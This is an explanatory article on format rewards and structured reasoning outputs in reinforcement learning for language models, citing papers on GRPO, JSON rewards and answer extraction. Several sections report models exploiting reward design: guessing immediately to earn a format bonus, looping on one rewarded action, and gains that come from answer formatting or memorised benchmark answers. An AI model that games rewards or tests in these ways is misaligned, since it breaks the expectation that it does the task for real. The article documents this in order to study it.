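# Structured intermediate outputs in language models: rewards for well-formed reasoning and answers that follow from it

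## What are structured intermediate outputs, and how are models trained to write them?

A structured intermediate output is text in a prescribed form that a language model must write before its final answer. It may be reasoning between a pair of tags, a field in JSON (a common text format for labelled data), a list of the states a program passes through, or a plan. A response's trace is its reasoning without the final answer.

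Take a small problem. A library shelf holds 45 books. Readers borrow 18 of them and later return 7. How many books does the shelf hold now? A model can answer in free text:

```
Readers take 18 of the 45 books, which leaves 27.
They bring back 7, so the shelf now holds 34.
```

It can put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags:

```
<reasoning>45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 = 34.</reasoning>
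<answer>34</answer>
```

It can fill in a JSON object with one field for each:

```
{"reasoning": "45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 = 34.", "answer": 34}
```

Or it can list the values it passes through:

```
at_start: 45
after_borrowing: 27
after_returns: 34
answer: 34
```

The tags and the JSON object mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, but the reasoning is still ordinary prose. In the list, each line before the answer is an intermediate prediction, a step whose claim can be checked on its own. For example, a program can subtract 18 from 45 and compare the result with the second line without having to interpret any prose.

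People ask models for a prescribed form partly so that software can find the final answer, which is hard to pick out of an ordinary paragraph automatically. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, uses a typical format, with the reasoning between tags and the prediction in a marked box, so that a program can compare the prediction with the known answer. People also ask for written steps because models often do better on hard questions after writing them out, and because a reader may be able to find the step that went wrong. Software can extract an answer as long as the outer form is right, but inspecting the steps is of little use unless they had something to do with the answer.

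### From scratchpads to tagged reasoning

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that must give the result of a long sum immediately therefore cannot do more computation for a harder one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) kept the architecture but trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, so that later tokens could draw on earlier ones. For 29 + 57, the training text showed, inside scratch tags, 9 + 7 giving 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8, followed by the answer, 86, after the closing tag. The models had 2 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

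The same team then had a model of about 137 billion parameters predict what a Python program would output. The scratchpad listed each line as the program executed it, followed by the values of the local variables as JSON. After fine-tuning on small synthetic programs, the model got 41.5% of test programs right with this listing and 20% without it. With no fine-tuning and only three worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 26.5% and 11%. The 26.5% includes answers where the model wrote its final value under the variable name "v0" instead of the required "output". It did this so often that its accuracy under strict marking would have been near zero. After training on only 374 human-written tasks, the model did worse with the listing, getting 5% right compared with 10% without it.

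A scratchpad of this kind stores earlier results so that later steps can reuse them. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the main difference between scratchpads and looser step-by-step prose. It adds that the stored results also give an outside checker more to verify, but that scratchpads do not explicitly check the move from one recorded state to the next.

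The looser prose soon became far more common because it needed no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. They defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to the final output. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with ordinary prompting. That limit applied to prompting the models of the time, but Nye's team had seen gains at a billion parameters or fewer by training on a narrow task.

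Two controls in the same paper tested why the steps help. In one, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so the gain seems to depend on writing actual steps before the answer. A JSON object with the answer field before the reasoning field would recreate the second control.

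Tagged reasoning became a standard target for reinforcement learning in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its prompt template told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. DeepSeek trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with one reward for correct answers and another for using the tags, and showed it no examples of reasoning. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer during training and came to include rechecking and alternative approaches. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started training the final DeepSeek-R1 on several thousand example conversations, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on examples.

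### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that is, training on example responses. Developers collect prompts together with finished responses, traces included. For each position in a response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which really comes next becomes more probable. Over a whole response, training lowers the quantity

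loss = − Σ log p(token t | prompt, all tokens before t)

Nye and colleagues trained models to write scratchpads this way. The model learns the format along with everything else in the examples. But the training objective weights trace tokens and answer tokens equally, and no term in it measures whether the answer follows from the trace. Good examples are also expensive, which is one reason Wei and colleagues gave for using prompting instead.

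Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses to copy. The model writes its own complete responses, called rollouts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models. *Tulu 3* used the existing method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the network that predicts human preferences with an answer checker. A correct response earned a fixed reward and any other response earned 0. In the library shelf example, the checker would look inside the answer tags and return 1 if it found 34. This is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a reward takes little effort to compute but does not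 identify which step caused the success or failure.

The training algorithm still has to turn those ones and zeros into changes in the model. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts with one another:

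1. For one prompt, the model writes a group of G rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16.
2. The checker gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. Each rollout receives an advantage, which states how far it lies above or below its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

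*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) uses an example with a group of five rollouts, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ 0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ −1.22. The five advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the two failures to the three successes.

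If all five rollouts are right, or all five wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with k correct rollouts out of G, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. They apply the same analysis to two common variants, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards unanimous groups. If a developer adds a second reward, say for correct tags, that reward accounts for all the differences in total reward within a group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

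With an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In the shelf example, the "27" in the trace and the "34" in the answer get the same advantage. If a rollout has bad steps but a right answer, the steps and the answer both get full credit.

### Four properties that a response can have or lack

Papers often use "faithfulness" to mean several different things. It helps to distinguish four properties, all of which are separate from whether the answer is correct.

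*Format compliance* is whether a program can parse the response as the prescribed structure. Suppose the prompt requires both reasoning tags and answer tags, and the model writes:

```
<reasoning>45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 = 34.</reasoning>
The shelf now holds 34 books.
```

A response can contain steps that match the problem and an answer that follows from them, and the model may well have used those steps to reach it, but a checker that looks for answer tags will still return 0 if the tags are missing. A response can also comply with the format while containing little reasoning, because compliance requires so little. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, score format with a yes-or-no check that is separate from the score for the answer. When they trained on open-ended prompts alone, the models often gave final answers with superficial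 reasoning or none of substance. A trace that reads "Let me work this out" and then stops would pass such a check. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required grammar, can enforce the format, but it can't ensure that the steps match the problem, that the answer follows from them, or that the model used them to reach it.

*Agreement* is whether the final answer is the one the trace concludes. It fails here:

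```
<reasoning>45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 = 34.</reasoning>
<answer>36</answer>
```

This response parses, and every step fits the problem, but a trace that ends in 34 does not account for an answer of 36. The answer may still depend partly on the trace. If the model made a slip while copying the 34, a different trace would still have led to a different answer. But the trace leaves out the slip, so it gives at best part of what produced the answer. Whenever an answer disagrees with its trace's conclusion, the trace is also an incomplete account of how the model reached that answer. If a trace reaches no conclusion, the answer has nothing to agree or disagree with.

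*Grounding* is whether the source text, image or program supports the steps that describe it. A response can fail on this alone and still be right:

```
<reasoning>Readers borrow 17, so 45 - 17 = 28.
They return 6, so 28 + 6 = 34.</reasoning>
<answer>34</answer>
```

The problem gives 18 and 7, but the two misreadings cancel. The answer follows from the trace, and an outcome reward gives it full credit. Wei and colleagues checked by hand 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found two in which faulty reasoning had reached the right number by coincidence. That low rate comes from a prompted model solving problems with numerical answers. It is a poor guide to models heavily rewarded for correct answers, or to yes-or-no questions, where a bad argument has an even chance of reaching the right answer.

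A trace is *causally faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. The text of a response cannot by itself show that causal faithfulness is missing. Suppose the prompt for the tagged response at the beginning had contained an answer key with "34" in it, and the model had copied that number and written steps to match. The response would still parse, its trace and answer would agree, and every step would be grounded, but the trace would not be causally faithful. The same text would be causally faithful if the model had relied on the subtraction and the addition. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but they said only that it suggests how the model *might* have reached an answer, and they left open what computation supports that answer. Testing for causal faithfulness requires an intervention, such as removing the key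 or altering a step, to see whether the answer changes.

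## How is a format reward designed, and when does it backfire?

A format reward is a reward for meeting the prescribed structure, whatever the content. Many later projects took their pattern from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with its separate tags for reasoning and answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a plain sum:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy and format parts of the reward have equal weight, and a program computes each from fixed rules. For programming problems, the accuracy rule runs the model's code on test cases instead of comparing its answer with a known one. The format rule rewards the model for putting its reasoning inside the thinking tags. DeepSeek wanted the tags so that people could separate the reasoning from the rest of the output and study it. DeepSeek set no rule for what the reasoning should contain.

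The accuracy reward also depends on format, because the program checks for a mathematical answer in a specified form, such as inside a box. A response without the box can lose the accuracy reward as well. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

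Other projects kept the sum but changed the weights. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes its reward as similar to DeepSeek's, but it gives 1.0 for a correct answer and only 0.1 for good formatting, so the training favours different responses.

### From a tag check to a reward

A tag check takes a few lines of code. This one uses the tags from the library shelf example:

```
tags = ["<reasoning>", "</reasoning>", "<answer>", "</answer>"]

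def format_reward(response):
    if any(response.count(t) != 1 for t in tags):
        return 0
    places = [response.index(t) for t in tags]
    return 1 if places == sorted(places) else 0
```

The format reward returns 1 if each tag appears exactly once and in the right order, and 0 otherwise. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), a project on small models that reason about video, also requires each tag to appear exactly once, which prevents a response from offering several answers in separate pairs of tags. But a response with empty reasoning tags still passes the check. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* gives 0.5 for correct tags, up to 0.5 more for length, and 1 for a correct answer, so tags and length together can earn as much as accuracy.

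A developer still has to decide how the check enters the total reward. The simplest choice, which DeepSeek made, is to add a bonus when the response passes. The check can also give partial credit, for example 0.25 for each of four tags that appears once. A penalty lowers the reward for malformed responses. A gate gives credit for the answer only if the response parses, while a softer gate lets a malformed response keep part of that credit, say 80%.

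Suppose a GRPO group has four rollouts, one for each combination of right or wrong answer and good or bad format. Suppose also that the program can recognise a correct answer even in a malformed response. The table gives each rollout's reward, followed by its advantage:

| Design | Correct, well-formed | Wrong, well-formed | Correct, malformed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added bonus of 1 | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
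| Added bonus of 0.1 | 1.1 (+1.09) | 0.1 (−0.90) | 1.0 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.09) |
| Reward of −1 if malformed | 1 (+1.51) | 0 (+0.30) | −1 (−0.90) | −1 (−0.90) |
| Gate | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Gate that keeps 80% | 1 (+1.21) | 0 (−0.99) | 0.8 (+0.77) | 0 (−0.99) |

With equal weights, a well-formatted wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct answer that lacks a tag, so the update favours neither. A bonus of 0.1 favours the correct answer. The reward of −1 makes the well-formatted wrong answer more likely and the correct answer without the tag less likely. The strict gate also makes that correct answer less likely, but it never rewards a wrong answer.

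An added format reward has no effect on a group in which every rollout is already well-formed. All the rollouts receive the same bonus, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it, so the advantages are the same as they would be for accuracy alone.

In GRPO, when a group's answers are all wrong or all right, the format bonus alone determines the update, and its size makes no difference. Suppose a group has four wrong rollouts, three of them well-formed. With a bonus of 1 the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0; with a bonus of 0.1 they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the advantages are +0.58 for each well-formed rollout and −1.73 for the other, because GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, and the smaller bonus makes both ten times smaller. A low weight therefore protects accuracy only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. On a question too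 hard for the model, even a tiny bonus can produce a full-sized update towards good form. This could happen often, since Bay and Yearick's estimate suggests that unanimous groups are common. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its update stays in proportion to the weight. With a gate, an all-wrong group produces no update, so the model doesn't learn even the format from it.

### Rewards for JSON

JSON breaks more easily than tags because one missing bracket can make the whole object unreadable. Developers often also supply a schema, which lists the fields an object must contain, their types and how they nest. If the schema is complicated, a yes-or-no check will return 0 for most attempts, so few groups of attempts will contain a success for the model to learn from.

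In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a finer check, a validator that returns the share of tokens in the output that are correct. They collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources, nested about 17 levels deep on average, and had models write objects to fit them. If the text does not parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads the break and checks the rest, so a missing bracket lowers the reward without reducing it to zero.

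Lu and colleagues compared training settings on Llama-3.2 3B, using 10,000 samples for each. The untrained model met 28.5% of the test schemas and their embedded instructions. Training with a yes-or-no check raised this to 31.2%, and adding the finer validator raised it to 35.6%. The model reached 44.9% with the yes-or-no check when it could also reason about the structure in comments alongside its JSON. The validator ignored these comments. Reasoning about the structure seems to have helped more than a more detailed reward.

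The main training runs took the same model to 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1 8B to 79.7%, compared with 60.6%. The advantage did not always carry over to a separate test of calling software tools through JSON, where reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter model (70.1% to 52.7%) but did worse on the smaller one (57.0% to 64.1%). In the basic schema task, the validator accepts any values that fit the schema, so it measures only form.

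A task with known values allows a reward for content as well. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to turn messy production records into filled-in JSON objects. Their main reward is 0 if the answer does not parse. Otherwise it is the average of two numbers. One is the share of fields whose values match the reference, counting every field that appears in either object. The other is the length of the shorter object divided by the length of the longer. For the library shelf, the reference might be

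```
{"at_start": 45, "borrowed": 18, "returned": 7, "now": 34}
```

If the model writes 36 in the last field, it matches three of the four fields and has the right length, so it gets (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875, which the program rounds to 0.9. If all four values are wrong but have the right number of digits, the model still gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, half the maximum reward.

The finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average in a test of about 6,500 records, while the full DeepSeek-R1 matched 41.4%. But Agarwal and colleagues, who work for a company that sells software to manufacturers, also fine-tuned their model on 10,000 worked examples after reinforcement learning. They did not train a version with a different reward, so we can't tell from the result how much this reward contributed.

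Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, did remove parts of their reward one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON, with a reward made of five weighted parts:

- 1.0 if the JSON parses
- 1.0 if all the required keys appear
- up to 0.4 for marking the output as a block of JSON code, with separate credit for the block and the label
- up to 0.5 for overlap between the content and a reference recipe
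- a small penalty for responses outside a set range of lengths

| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without the parsing reward | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the required-keys reward | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the code-block reward | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Each part mainly affected the property it measured. Without the required-keys reward, the model still wrote valid JSON but often left out fields such as the cooking steps. Content accuracy hardly changed in any of the runs, which suggests that rewarding form neither taught the model much about recipes nor hindered it.

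Hu and Wu also found that the parsing score rose during the first 100 of 250 training steps and that content improved more slowly afterwards. They describe this as a curriculum that emerged by itself. But they had given parsing twice the weight of content, and said they did this to make the model learn syntax first, so the order is weak evidence about what a model would do under another reward. The paper's figures also need caution because it puts the highest possible reward at 3.2, although its weights add up to 2.9, and reports two different starting scores for the same test.

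An object can match its schema and still contain wrong values. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models an image, a schema and a user's instruction, and measured schema compliance separately from field accuracy. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met the schema more than 95% of the time, but even with lenient matching, at most about 19% of a model's objects were fully correct. Of two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL met the schema in 87.2% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 47.7%, yet they filled in 57.3% and 58.4% of the fields correctly. A reward for schema compliance alone would score Qwen2.5-VL much higher, although Qwen3-VL was slightly more accurate. Feng and colleagues also trained models on this task, which improved schema compliance by up to 20% and field accuracy by up to 13%.

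### How format rewards have gone wrong

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train base models, which have had no fine-tuning to follow instructions, on sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems. They usually gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they also trained two models with a reward of −1 for any response that broke the required format, such as one without its final answer in a box.

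Llama-3.1-8B had trouble following the format. Early in training its responses became much longer without becoming more accurate, and then training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The paper shows these runs only as curves and gives no final scores. Under the usual reward, the average over six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for the Llama model and from 40.3% to 55.2% for the Qwen model.

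The four-rollout example explains much of the Llama result. Under the −1 rule, a correct answer without a box gets the same reward as a wrong one without a box, and less than a wrong answer inside a box. A model that often forgets the box therefore loses the reward for many correct answers. The Qwen result is harder to explain, since the penalty has no effect on a group in which every response complies. Long responses may have reached the length limit before they got to the box, so that the penalty fell mainly on long reasoning, but the published curves don't show whether this happened. The experiment tested only one penalty size, so it doesn't show that a small bonus for tags would do similar damage.

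In a second case, the format reward discouraged steps that the developers wanted. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen2.5-VL, to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a sparse sample of frames. At each turn it writes a thought inside one pair of tags and an action inside another. The action can request more frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give an answer. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model's use of actions other than answering dropped rapidly early in training, because answering at once, even with a guess, could earn the format reward, while each additional action risked a format error and a reward of zero.

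Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say an immediate guess is right 30% of the time and always well-formed. Using actions raises accuracy to 50% among well-formed responses, but 20% of attempts contain a format error and get nothing. The expected rewards are then:

| Format reward | Guess at once | Use actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.48 |
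| None | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Looking at the video is a better strategy than guessing when only accuracy is rewarded or when the format reward is small, but guessing is better when the format reward is large.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. In their system, a malformed action causes an error that ends the rollout, so the model can earn the accuracy reward only if its actions are well formed. They also tried a bonus for every action, but the model then repeated one simple action in a loop, and its reasoning broke down into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped the collapse. In some successful rollouts, the model still requested different frames from the ones it had settled on in its thoughts, so the team added rules that reduce the reward to zero when thought and action conflict. The rules also improved accuracy. Trained this way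 on one benchmark's training set, the model answered 56.1% of that benchmark's test questions correctly, compared with 27.8% for the original Qwen model. That gain reflects the whole method, including the supervised fine-tuning and the ability to request frames, so it doesn't measure the effect of dropping the format reward.

A format reward can also fail because the check doesn't fit the prompt. Some templates, such as the one in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), end with the opening reasoning tag, so the model begins writing just after it. If a program applied the tag check above only to the model's text, it would return 0 for every response that continued correctly, because the opening tag would be missing. It could return 1 only for a response that repeated the tag. If no rollout repeated it, all the format rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing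 from them. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by restoring the opening tag before their program checks the response.

### Getting the format without rewarding it separately

Open-Reasoner-Zero used no format reward. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with PPO instead of GRPO. The reward was 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Even before training, the base model often produced well-formed responses to their prompt, and the share of such responses rose quickly early in training. Hu and colleagues concluded that complicated rewards were unnecessary and that the model might exploit them.

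The format still affected the reward. A response without answer tags gave the program nothing to compare, so it scored 0 even if the correct number appeared elsewhere. Hu and colleagues had in effect made the format a gate, with no reward for a well-formed wrong answer. Their template also helped the model follow the format by asking for the answer tags twice and supplying the opening reasoning tag. A weaker model or a vaguer prompt might not give the same result.

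*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, nevertheless lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the projects that use a format reward, and cites it for the finding that this reward reaches its maximum within about 60 steps. The project's own paper contradicts the claim that it uses a format reward. The survey also notes that no rigorous experiment had shown format rewards to be effective. *RL-Struct* has since tested the parts of one such reward, but on a task where the goal was to produce the structured object itself. None of the experiments described here compares DeepSeek's equal bonus with a smaller bonus, a gate and no format reward on the same model and problems.

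### When a separate format reward helps

Whether a separate format reward is useful depends first on how often the model already produces the format. If it does so almost always, as Qwen2.5 did with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt, the reward has little left to teach. If it never does, every rollout gets the same format reward, which gives GRPO no signal to learn from. Such a model needs examples first. FrameThinker learned the form of its actions from only 2,392 examples. Fine-tuning on examples can also lower final accuracy. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The model started out better but ended less accurate than one trained straight from the base model, and 500 steps of fine-tuning reduced final accuracy more than 100 steps did.

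Between those extremes, a separate format reward helps most when some rollouts are well-formed but few are correct. A gate gives almost no signal then, because the model has to get both the format and the answer right. A bonus can teach the format while the answers are still wrong, and partial credit can do the same for a complicated schema that almost no response meets in full. The developer has to make sure that skipping the work isn't the safest way to earn the bonus, which is the problem FrameThinker ran into. With an accuracy reward of 1, the bonus should also stay well below 1, so that a correct answer with a missing tag still scores higher than a well-formed wrong one.

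A separate format reward also makes sense if the checker can find the answer without the structure. A checker that recognises "34" anywhere in the text gives the model no extra reward for using reasoning tags, so a developer who wants a clearly marked trace for people to read has to reward the tags directly or enforce them in some other way. One option for JSON is constrained decoding. In Hu and Wu's tests, it made every object valid without any reward but slowed generation from about 91 tokens per second to 15.

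Switching off the format bonus makes sense when nearly all responses comply. If all eight answers in a group are right but one response lacks a closing tag, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, whatever the size of the bonus. If the tag is missing because the response reached the length limit, the update makes a long, correct piece of reasoning less likely.

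## How does a required format change measured accuracy?

A required format can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy. Training a model to put its answer where the marking program looks can raise its score even if its answers are no better, but asking it to write in a strict structure can lower its score on problems it could otherwise solve. The size of both effects depends heavily on how the experimenters find and mark the answers.

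### How a program finds the answer

Most benchmarks rely on an answer extractor, a program that searches a response for its final answer and compares it with the known one. Here are two responses to the library shelf problem:

```
The shelf now holds 34 books.
The shelf now holds \boxed{34} books.
```

The second response uses a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer, a common convention for mathematics. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong. This is strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it appears in the required form. Lenient scoring also accepts an answer from elsewhere in the response, for example by taking the last number. Lenient scoring can also be wrong. If a response ends "the shelf now holds 34 of its original 45 books", taking the last number gives 45 instead of 34.

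Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write strict accuracy as a product:

strict accuracy = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy among those responses

Suppose a model boxes half its answers, and 80% of both the boxed and the unboxed answers are right. Its strict accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If training teaches it to box every answer, its strict accuracy doubles to 80% and its lenient accuracy stays at 80%.

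Chang and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash marks (`####`), and the reward required them. The strict score used the first answer after the hash marks. The lenient score used that answer if there was one, and otherwise the last number in the response.

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Change in lenient score |
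|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +4.6 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +4.1 points |

Most of each gain under strict scoring came from answers the strict extractor had previously missed. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict accuracy from 11.1% to 54.4%, about two thirds of the improvement from training. When Chang and colleagues removed the hash marks from the reward and kept only the check for a correct answer, the model's average gain in strict accuracy over three training runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

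Two people also judged the final answers in a sample of the responses and whether those answers were right. Based on their labels, the real gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B was between 2 and 5 points, depending on how unclear responses are counted. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from −27 to +30 points. Even so, the strict gain exceeded the human-judged gain by at least 34 points.

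### Gains outside the training subject

Developers often train a model on mathematics, test it on other subjects and take a higher score as a sign that its reasoning has improved more generally. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of such a gain comes from the extractor. The method needs no new training. Lyu took the responses of a base model and its RLVR-trained version, and scored them once with extractors copied from public code and once with a single extractor that accepts a stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. Then

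format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with the single extractor

One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained version ended with a boxed B. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers missed the first. Over 500 questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points with that extractor and by 9.8 points with Lyu's, so 20.8 points of the larger gain came from the change in format.

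Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL releases, which include the SimpleRL-Zoo models, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. Base models boxed 26.6% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, and trained models boxed 58.3%. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of such answers, and the format gain for extractors that read only boxes was close to zero.

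Lyu's extractor could itself have caused the result, so language models also read 2,720 of the responses without access to the answer key or the extractors' readings. Based on their readings, the share was 77%. With Lyu's extractor, the share was 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of public extractor. On the ARC-Challenge responses above, accuracy rose by only 1.0 point with an extractor that also reads letters in the text, and fell by 1.8 points with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". The 82% comes almost entirely from extractors that look for a box first, which Lyu chose to apply to these benchmarks. It does not measure how much of the gain in the published SimpleRL-Zoo scores is format gain, because that project used a different prompt and evaluation script. The result also does not hold for every model. For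 a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked it to.

### Rewards for the box alone

If part of a gain comes from format, a reward for format alone should produce some of it. Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to Lyu, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for writing a boxed expression raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

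Boxing answers may have made existing answers readable, or training may have changed which answers the model gave. Lyu found that models of this kind boxed nearly all their readable MATH-500 answers before training, so the first explanation seems incomplete. But Shao and colleagues may have used a prompt that produced fewer boxed answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such training can also bring out memorised answers. They gave models only the first part of a benchmark question and checked whether the models could complete the question and answer it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. Yan and colleagues then followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B as Shao's team trained it with rewards for incorrect answers. The probability the model assigned to the correct MATH-500 answers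 rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of the problems and answers fell. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

This part of the analysis used rewards for wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much of the 13.8-point gain from the format reward came from memory. Yan and colleagues suggest that format accounts for a smaller gain on LiveMathBench, a benchmark the models had probably not seen. The models improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random.

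A format reward can also change how a model writes without improving its answers. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest set of numbers that rise in value when read in their original order. The model had to give the sequence's length and list its members. When rewarded only for the correct sequence length, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short answers. In a second version, 90% of the reward was for the correct length and 10% was for the format, which included reasoning tags. This model's responses stayed about as long as the base model's, and its entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, stayed higher.

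The two versions reached similar accuracy on both the length and the exact sequence. With the format bonus, nearly every response contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code step by step to get its answer. Alam and Rastogi could predict both trained versions' length answers quite well from simple features of the list, which suggests that the two relied on similar shortcuts. They also allowed the version with the format bonus 7,680 tokens per response instead of 2,048, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference in response length.

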